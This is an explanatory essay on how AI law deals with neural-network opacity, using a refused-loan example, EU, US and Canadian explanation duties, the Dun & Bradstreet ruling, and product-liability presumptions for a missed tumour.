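# Should AI law assume that neural networks will stay opaque, or plan for progress in interpretability?

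## What does it mean for a neural network to be opaque, and how can a law bet on it?

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced an output, even with full access to every number inside it. This matters to law because courts, regulators and people affected by decisions are used to asking for reasons. A bank officer who turns down a loan can usually give reasons, but a neural network returns a score or a sentence, and any reasons for it are somewhere in a very long calculation. Some lawmakers require an explanation anyway, while others settle for tests of how the model behaves. Both groups are relying on a guess about how much scientists will be able to find out, and that guess may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

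### A calculation that nobody wrote

A lender might use a neural network to assess loan applicants. The network takes in an applicant's details as numbers, such as income, age of the oldest account and missed payments. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, until the last layer produces one number, which the lender reads as the chance of default. The numbers the network computes along the way for a given applicant are called its activations. The weights stay the same for every applicant and hold everything the network has learned.

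No programmer chooses the weights. Training starts with random weights. A program runs the network on past loans, compares its estimates with what the borrowers did, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Developers design this procedure but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the companies that train such models, acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken the process to growing something rather than building it.

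The lender's engineers cannot say why the network refused the loan, even though they can print every weight, record every activation, rerun the same application and get the same result, or change any intermediate value and see the effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knows the precise reaction in every cell of a body.

Neural networks are opaque partly because millions or billions of weights contribute to each output together. Their parts also don't always match human concepts. Researchers found that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so there may be no unit for "unstable income" to look up. The learned method can be strange, too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a toy network trained on a task with known answers: modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network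 used Fourier transforms, which break a quantity down into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and the real thing

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three situations that people confuse when they call an algorithm opaque. The owner may keep it secret, the people who need to understand it may lack the training to read code or statistics, or the scale and form of machine learning may prevent even trained people with full access from following what the model does. Only the third is opacity in the strict sense, and it is the only one addressed by interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms people can understand and check.

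In practice, much of the opacity people encounter is plain secrecy. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is often cited as a black box. Yet Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that a model of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts about as accurately. The prediction task therefore does not require a model that defendants cannot understand.

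DNA software is a starker example of the same thing. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveys 24 US proceedings in which the parties fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A court did order it for a comparable program, FST, and an audit of the code revealed that the program left out weakly informative parts of the DNA. Nobody could have spotted this omission from the documentation, and it later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Finding it required a court order and someone who could read the code, but no new science.

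A law on trade secrets, or one that pays for experts, can therefore be effective whatever happens in interpretability research. But progress in interpretability may not help claimants without such laws. If researchers learn to read models, but only the company that owns a model has the access, staff and computing power to do it, the company will be able to read the system in a dispute while the claimant still can't.

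### One refused loan

Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 asks for a loan and the lender's network turns her down.

The quickest way to tell her something is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a finished model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes a form that has since become popular, the counterfactual explanation. It might tell her that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. A program finds this by varying the inputs until the answer changes, without examining the inside of the network. The explanation gives her something she can act on, and it can be strictly true, since the lender can enter £45,000 and check. But it doesn't show how the network got from her details to the refusal, and other changes might also have changed the answer. *Counterfactual Explanations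 and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) also points out that the advice holds only if the lender has not changed the model by the time she applies again.

Post-hoc explanations can also conflict. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes credit-score notices that list a customer's low credit use as a strength and her small number of accounts as a weakness. It is unclear from such a notice whether she should borrow more or less.

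Chen and colleagues propose replacing the network with an interpretable-by-design model, one whose reasoning people can read directly. They built theirs from about 10,000 home-equity credit applications, with 23 facts about each. It works like a scoring table that gives points for each fact, combines them into subtotals for groups of related facts, and then produces a total. One fact is an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, with higher figures for safer borrowers. Everyone with an estimate on file starts at −1.094 points. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768, below 76 a further 0.595, below 71 another 0.748, and below 64 another 0.782. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets all four additions and scores 1.799 points towards "risky" on this fact, while one with 73 scores 0.269. A refused applicant can follow the sum from beginning to end, so the model itself serves as the explanation.

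Rudin thinks lenders and courts should mostly use inherently interpretable models, and argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones on data that come in meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. Photographs and free text, which account for much of what people now use neural networks for, are harder, as Rudin concedes for images. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) raise a smaller worry in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Some researchers had treated attention, a component of language models that weights the words in a text, as readable by nature, until others tested it and found reasons for doubt.

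Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of an existing network and how they produce its behaviour. It follows three steps that Sharkey and colleagues take from reverse engineering in general: researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. In the case of the loan, they might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever an applicant has changed jobs often and that pushes the score towards refusal. If the network approved the application when they suppressed the pattern and reran it, the applicant would have a different sort of reason from the £45,000. This reason identifies something that happened inside the network, and it ought to hold for other applicants too.

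Whichever explanation the applicant gets, she will want to know how faithful it is, meaning how closely it matches the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the lender fits a small, simple model to imitate its network, reads "low income" off the imitation and gives her that as the reason. The network had in fact relied on her postcode, which correlates with income. The reason is false even if the imitation matches nearly all of the network's decisions, and if she gets a raise but doesn't move house, she may well be refused again.

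If Rudin is right, this has happened with a real system. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, so the simple model could approximate the scores while using different factors. This doesn't settle whether the scores are fair. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

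Courts have a problem because nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. They also consider perfect faithfulness unrealistic, and want researchers to measure degrees of it and say when a method is faithful enough, which leaves open what it must be faithful enough for.

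### What the law wants explanations for

The least demanding use is letting a person contest a decision. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) reviewed when US law requires people to explain themselves. They concluded that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. They argued that one can often answer all three without looking inside the model. For example, one can test whether race played a part in a refusal by rerunning the application with only the race changed.

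This is a strong argument, and it suggests that much of the law depends less on interpretability than it first appears. It has limits, most of which Doshi-Velez and colleagues set out. Somebody has to know in advance which factors to ask about. A model can also reconstruct age or social status from shopping records, so changing or deleting the column that lists them may reveal little about whether they affected the decision. So contesting a refusal takes only a fairly shallow understanding of one decision, but that understanding has to be correct. If an explanation method is wrong one time in ten, about one in ten applicants who rely on it will argue against something that wasn't the reason for their refusal.

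*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how little explanation a court may accept. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge could use COMPAS at sentencing even though the defendant could not examine how the company calculated his score. He could check his answers to the questionnaire and see the result. Cen and colleagues object that inputs and outputs from one case cannot show whether the score reflected something about him or about a group he belonged to.

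A regulator who wants to verify safety has a much harder job, because the cases that matter have not happened yet. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple has a paper label on it with the word "phone", CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this, and a post-hoc method that highlights the label as the influential part of the picture wouldn't explain it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires understanding how the whole system is organised, and that explanations of single decisions cannot provide this, however many there are.

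The regulator also needs to claim that the network contains nothing dangerous, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes credible claims of absence as largely out of reach so far. Two inspectors should also reach the same finding, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that the statement to be filed with a regulator differed in 73.2% of pairs of defensible analysis settings, on one small model and one task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that monitoring or steering a model may need only a rough explanation, while a guarantee needs a very precise one.

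Proving cause in court falls somewhere in between. As with the contested loan, only one event needs explaining, but the claimant has to show that a fault or defect caused the harm, against an opponent with its own experts. Statistics alone are not enough. Figures showing that a lender approves more men than women, other things being equal, are good evidence of bias, but, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, they cannot be used to assign blame for a particular decision. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) suggests that post-hoc explanations may not be enough either, and predicts that opacity will remain among the most serious obstacles for victims. The claimant needs a causal account of one output that holds up under cross-examination. She doesn't need to know how the rest of the model works or, in most civil cases, to be certain.

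Public accountability requires a different kind of explanation. In a democratic society, people who make decisions for others commonly give reasons, a practice that *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) traces through both making and applying law. Citizens who ask why a city uses a certain model to allocate housing want to know what sort of considerations it takes into account, how often it errs and who chose it, rather than how it handled one applicant. A rough description is often enough if it is honest. Precision matters less here than having someone outside the developer to answer to. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) stresses that accountability requires an outside forum that can evaluate the information, and consequences that follow from it. Much of this is possible even when nobody can interpret the model, because its purpose, purchase, training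 data and error rate can be learned from people and records.

### Finding the bet in a rule

A legal rule contains an empirical bet when it depends on an assumption about what people can or will know about models. Legislators seldom write the assumption down and may not notice that they have made it. One can find it by asking how the rule would work if interpretability succeeded and how it would work if interpretability stalled.

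"Succeeded" must mean that interpretability works for the rule's purpose. Researchers could become very good at explaining individual refusals but remain far from a safety guarantee, in which case a bet on interpretability would have succeeded for a rule about refusals but not for one about guarantees. "Stalled" means that methods stay roughly as good as they are while people keep deploying models. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warned in 2017 that the trade-offs between explanation, statistical evidence and mathematical proof would shift as technology changed. Such shifts can turn a sensible rule into a bad one even if nobody amends it.

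Four invented clauses, all addressed to the same lender, show the main kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Invented clause | If interpretability succeeds | If it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that people can explain models | "A lender shall give every refused applicant the true reasons for which its model refused." | Applicants get real reasons, at a reasonable cost. | Lenders give up neural networks, or send reasons that nobody can check. |
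| Assumes that people cannot explain models | "A lender need give no reasons for a model's refusal if the model passes a yearly test for error and discrimination." | Applicants go without reasons that the lender could now supply. | The test catches overall bias; no applicant learns about her own case. |
| Tied to current methods | "A lender shall explain each refusal by the best methods recognised at the time." | The duty becomes stricter as methods improve. | The duty stays as weak as the methods. |
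| Depends on neither | "A lender shall compensate any applicant who met its published criteria and was refused, whatever the cause." | Payment is due as before; lenders may find their errors sooner. | Payment is due as before. |

A lender can satisfy the clause on true reasons by switching to a scoring table. If Rudin is right about data in columns, the lender loses little by switching, and the clause is hardly a bet on interpretability because it just steers the choice of model. A model that reads medical scans may have no such substitute. The same wording would then either ban the model or encourage people to give merely plausible reasons, which are easy to produce. Doshi-Velez and colleagues worry about the ban, since a duty to explain can lead people to choose a system with tidier reasons over a more accurate one.

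The yearly-test clause's failure would be harder to notice. If researchers learned to explain lending models' decisions well, the lender would still pass its test, and refused applicants wouldn't complain about missing explanations because they wouldn't know that anyone could provide them. Someone would have to review the clause, but it doesn't require anyone to do so.

Tying the duty to the best recognised methods may be the obvious compromise, but somebody has to decide which methods count as recognised. If the field stalls, the best available method may still be unfaithful, and a lender could fully comply by sending a misleading letter. Naming a particular method in the statute would be worse. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* finds that rules falling behind technology is an especially bad problem for specific explanation requirements, and that more flexible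 requirements adapt faster.

The remaining clause, on compensation, copies strict liability, under which a defendant pays for an injury it caused whether or not it did anything wrong. How the lender's model reached its decision is irrelevant, so the clause works whether or not neural networks stay opaque. However, careful lenders pay as well as careless ones, and the applicant gets money but no explanation. Strict liability can also still depend on interpretability, because it requires proof that the defendant caused the injury. A refusal letter makes that trivial to prove. But when a car running two companies' software crashes, the court has to work out which system caused the crash, and someone may have to interpret the models to do so.

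## What must be explained when software decides about a person?

Real legal duties to explain are vaguer than the four invented clauses, and much depends on what judges will accept as an explanation. European Union law now includes a duty to explain in three places. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and Canada's bank supervisor has issued a guideline on how banks should manage their models.

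### A phone contract for €10 a month

The oldest European right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The right depends on Article 22, which protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 has exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but even then the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

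Lawyers disagreed for years about how much explanation the GDPR required. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it gave nobody a right to an explanation of a particular decision. They found only a "right to be informed", which a company could satisfy with limited, general information about how its system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can use it, at least to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. Some national courts took the narrow view. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, cites rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which required companies to disclose how much each factor counted across all cases, but not what had counted in the complainant's own case.

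The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled what must be explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically scored her as insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The firm went to court, pleading trade secrecy. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to AlgoSoc (2024), the little she learned suggested a fairly good rating, which made the refusal more puzzling.

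In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the firm had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the ruling but refused because it thought the firm had done enough, although the firm had told CK nothing more since then. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what information the firm owed her. It appointed an expert, who wanted the firm to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court believed that only this would let anyone verify the explanation, and in 2022 it asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

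The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand what information about her was used in the decision and how. The Court suggested that a company might say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation like the £45,000 in the refused loan example. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible to the person who asked. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, a description of every step in the calculation fails for the same reason.

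A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets must now give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. Companies may still be able to keep a formula from a customer, but only if the authority or court agrees.

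After this judgment, it is hard to argue that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, so Selbst and Powles seem to have been closer to right. But the Court required the explanation to be easy to understand and to faithfully describe what the company "actually applied", and these requirements can conflict. The expert's long list was meant to let CK check the firm's account. She can't tell whether a short letter in plain language is accurate just by reading it.

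The list also suggests that the score came from a formula that assigned values to ranges of each factor, much like the scoring table for home-equity loans. If so, Dun & Bradstreet could understand its own model, and CK's problem was secrecy. The leading European case on explanation therefore gives little guidance on what a company must explain when it uses a large neural network and nobody can state the principles the network applied. A strict court could tell the company to work out those principles or stop using the network, while a lenient one could follow the Court's suggestion and accept a counterfactual, which the company can produce without examining the network's internal workings.

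### When a person signs the refusal

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's score is itself the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, sets a lower threshold by covering any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing, and for a review of the decision.

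The third European right comes from Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that people refused loans will have to rely on the credit directive. Article 86 may matter most to people such as job applicants, when a recruiter looks at a ranking and makes the final choice herself.

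A recruiter can explain the system's role without interpretability research. She can tell an applicant that the software ranked him 212th out of 300 and that she interviewed the top 40. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to explain. If she simply followed the ranking, the elements that mattered are inside the model, which she probably rents from another company. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organisation with the duty to explain often doesn't hold the evidence it would need. Article 13 of the Act may help, because it covers what suppliers must tell the organisations that use their systems.

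It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An applicant can therefore argue that the right exists now, while an employer can answer that it cannot apply until the rules on high-risk systems take effect.

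### Reasons for refusing credit

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

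The commentary suggests ways of choosing those reasons. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. This is easy with a scoring table. A neural network doesn't give points for separate factors, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc method to produce something similar. One popular method, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs, so that low income might account for a third of a refusal. The drafters had in mind a model whose parts could be added up, though they probably weren't making a prediction about neural networks.

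In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published circulars on lenders that use complex algorithms. In its view, a lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too complicated to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but the duty in the statute remained, so a lender that can't identify its reasons is still breaking the law. Some states are extending requirements beyond credit. Colorado re-enacted its AI statute in May 2026 and will require explanations of consequential decisions more generally from 1 January 2027.

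The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, issued Guideline E-23 on model risk in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Model risk is the danger that an institution loses money or harms its customers because a model is wrong or misused. The guideline covers both AI models and older statistical ones, and the supervisor expects stricter controls for riskier models. The bank's own staff and its supervisor need to understand the model, and they can ask for tests and documents that a customer would never see. The guideline gives a refused customer no right to a letter explaining the decision.

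### Hollow explanations

Several papers published in 2026 conclude that explanations of this sort do little to help the people who receive them. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, who found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Their finding is about academic work, though, and a lender could in principle write a good letter without researchers' help.

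Górski, a Polish scholar, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", in which the company formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can use. He based this view on EU law, the technical literature and his own experience of building such systems, and did not test letters on borrowers. The most concrete evidence he cites comes from earlier studies in which a program marked the passages of a text that had most influenced its classification. People who saw these explanations were unsure how to interpret them, and lawyers found them quite unlike the facts and arguments they normally work with.

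Górski proposes that companies justify their decisions instead. He points out that we don't expect a judge to report which neurons fired while she decided a case, and we are satisfied if her written reasons support the result. A bank that refuses an application should likewise set out the facts of the application, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument from them to the refusal.

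The comparison with judges has a weakness. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if the written reasons don't support it, so those reasons matter whatever the judge was really thinking. Banks mostly have no duty to lend, and a bank could write a flawless justification based on income when its network had refused the applicant because of her postcode. Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit its mistakes. This could easily produce the plausible but unfaithful reasons that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

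Legal experts who looked at the existing methods were not convinced either. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars explanations from these methods and asked for their reactions. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, and found that the scholars judged an explanation largely by whether it would help someone exercise her rights. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment, issued shortly after the study appeared, took much the same approach. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) compares the properties of such methods with the AI Act's requirements and ranks the methods by how far they could help a company comply.

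In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) work out more precisely what a refused applicant would have to show for a bank to reverse its decision by its own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying, given the facts on file, is above some threshold, say 90%. It doesn't know that chance either, so it uses a model's estimate. The applicant has good grounds for a reversal if she would have repaid, or if people with her characteristics repay more than 90% of the time and the bank's estimate was too low.

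Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular kinds of explanation cannot establish either of these things. Suppose the applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with £200 more income. She objects that two people so similar should get the same answer. Even if she is right, this shows only that the bank would misjudge one of them, and that could be the imaginary applicant with the extra £200, who should have been refused too. The explanation has revealed an error close to her case, but most models make some errors.

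LIME, another common method, gives even less. It fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one applicant and reports whether each factor raises or lowers the estimate. If it reports that a higher income would lower her estimated chance of repaying, she may reasonably think that something is wrong. If she is right and the linear model fits closely enough, some of the network's estimates for similar cases must be inaccurate, but perhaps by too little to change anyone's decision. Anchors, a method that looks for a set of facts sufficient to keep the decision the same in nearly all similar cases, can show at most that the decision in some similar case is wrong. The applicant's intuition may also be mistaken. Very high incomes sometimes go with irregular earnings, for example, so a model might be right to give a lower estimate for them.

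The same paper identifies evidence that would help her more. One option is to train many models by the bank's procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting weights. If 60 out of 100 refuse her and 40 approve her, one of the two groups must be wrong about what her file warrants, so a model picked at random has at least roughly a 40% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the facts on file are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. She could also find a mistake in her file and enter the corrected facts to see whether the decision changes. Or she could bring evidence that the model didn't use, just as a student flagged for cheating by software might produce dated drafts. None of this requires anyone to understand the network's inner workings, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence.

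Their result is narrower than their paper's title suggests, because they hold the bank to its own standards and set aside challenges to those standards. If an explanation shows that the network relied on race, the applicant has a strong complaint even if the bank was right that she would default. The result is also limited to methods that vary a model's inputs and watch its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability might one day show exactly how the network arrived at its estimate, but somebody would still have to compare that estimate with how often people like her repay, which is information the network doesn't contain.

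The reasons given in US refusal letters may also depend on the type of model the lender uses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make identical predictions and still get different explanations. Linear models and models built from decision trees differed systematically in which factors were listed as important, on every dataset and with both SHAP and LIME. A lender that chooses between two equally accurate models may therefore also be choosing which reasons appear in its letters. The two models' letters could both be accurate, because models can reach the same answer by different routes, just as two loan officers can turn down the same person for different reasons. But an applicant who reads "too many recent enquiries" will probably take it as a fact about her finances, when it could reflect the type of model used.

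### The clutch pedal

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* defends explanations based on simplified models with the example of a driver whose engine has stalled. If she truthfully says that she forgot to press the clutch, she has given a genuine explanation, even though it leaves out nearly all the physics and chemistry of the car. Scientists also use simplified models to explain things, such as the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules.

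This seems right but incomplete. Regulation B's commentary already takes this approach by requiring lenders to name the factors behind a refusal but not to explain the mechanism. A refused borrower has little use for a list of activations, and the Court of Justice was sensible to tell companies not to send one.

The driver's explanation is good because the clutch really was the cause, and she can confirm it by pressing the pedal next time. A letter that gives income as the reason when the network used the postcode is false, so it doesn't count as a simplified explanation in this sense. The reply is therefore a sound objection to requiring companies to describe a model's internals, but companies still have to be right about what mattered. They can check one factor at a time with the rerun test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended. That becomes harder when hundreds of inputs overlap,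 or when the input is a job applicant's essay, which has no obvious factor to change.

*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. This is too pessimistic for a credit score built from two dozen named facts, but more persuasive for a language model that reads a whole application and writes a recommendation. Another objection, cited in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), is that people need both statistical training and knowledge of the field to interpret counterfactual explanations correctly, and companies cannot assume their customers have both.

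### If the science succeeds or stalls

Interpretability would be good enough for these duties if companies could find out, at a reasonable cost, what really led a neural network to a particular decision.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 | If interpretability succeeds | If it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | In force | Companies can describe what their networks "actually applied", and courts may stop accepting less. | Courts settle for counterfactuals, or companies avoid networks for fully automated decisions. |
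| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | In force since 20 November | Borrowers get a true account of the logic, even where an employee made the final decision. | Lenders keep to simple models or send general descriptions. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Start date open to dispute | Organisations can explain what drove the output, if their suppliers tell them. | Organisations explain where the software fits into the procedure, and little else. |
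| US Regulation B | In force, circulars withdrawn | Letters name the factors that really counted. | Letters name whichever factors the lender's chosen method picks out. |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | Banks add a new kind of check to their model reviews. | Banks rely on testing, monitoring and limits on use. |

The GDPR duty relies the most on progress in interpretability, because of the word "actually". That may not be risky for lending. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and their experts can already understand those. The risk is greater for decisions based on free text, images or recorded interviews, where a company may have no understandable model to use instead.

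Article 86 depends less on progress in interpretability, since much of what it requires concerns the decision-making procedure. Its weakness is that an organisation could describe the procedure in detail and still say almost nothing about why it rejected the applicant, and a court might struggle to explain what more the organisation should have done.

Failures would be harder to notice under Regulation B than under the European rules. A lender must send its letter within 30 days whether or not its explanation method works, and the applicant can't tell from the letter whether the stated reason is right. The applicant might spend a year paying off a credit card that had nothing to do with the refusal. A regulator could detect wrong reasons by changing the stated factors in a sample of refused applications and running them again, which requires access to the model but no advance in interpretability.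 Guideline E-23 depends least on such an advance, because the supervisor can ask a bank to limit or replace a model that nobody understands well enough for its purpose.

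## How do liability and safety rules cope with models nobody can fully read?

Someone who seeks compensation from a manufacturer for an injury usually has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the product runs on a neural network, both the defect and how it caused the injury may be hidden in millions of weights that even the manufacturer can't interpret. Lawmakers can help injured people by changing what they have to prove. Compensation is little use after a large enough disaster, so for the most powerful models lawmakers also try to prevent harm, by making companies test the models or publish what they are doing about the risks.

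### The missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to look for nodules (small growths) in CT scans of the lungs. In March 2027 the software marks a woman's scan as clear, and a busy radiologist agrees. Ten months later she has lung cancer at a stage that is much harder to treat. Another radiologist looks at the old scan and sees the nodule. She sues the company that made the software.

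The patient's claim falls under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), if the company put the software on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Directive into national law. It treats software as a product. The patient doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but Article 10 still requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

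The defect is hard to prove. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one missed nodule doesn't prove that the software falls short, because good radiologists miss nodules too. The court must consider all the circumstances, including any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". That helps her, but she also needs to know how the software performs on other patients.

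She can get this from the company. Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The old scan and the second radiologist's opinion should be enough. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also make the company present the material in a form that people can understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. A similar rule could have helped defendants facing TrueAllele's secret source code.

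The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty to keep logs. It does the same if the patient shows that the software obviously malfunctioned. The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if that kind of harm is typical of such a defect.

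None of this helps much if the company has obeyed every rule, disclosed everything and still can't say why its network missed the nodule. Article 10(4) covers that situation by requiring the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely. Recital 48, in the Directive's preamble, gives the example of a causal link that she could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". She has to argue that the difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them or explain which features of the system cause them, because doing so would require her to understand the model.

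### Four in a hundred, thirty in a hundred

Suppose the company's test results show that the software misses 4 nodules in every 100 on most scanners but 30 on the make her hospital uses, and nobody knows why. If the patients are otherwise alike, the software would have missed about 4 of those 30 anyway, so the chance that the scanner problem caused it to miss her nodule is about 26 in 30, or 87%. A court could easily find it likely that the software was defective and that the defect caused the miss, and so presume both.

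The company can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the nodule was so faint that the software would have missed it on any scanner. Arguing that nobody understands the network would not help, because under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that follows. The company also cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the radiologist, since Article 13 does not allow a reduction on the ground that a third party contributed to the damage.

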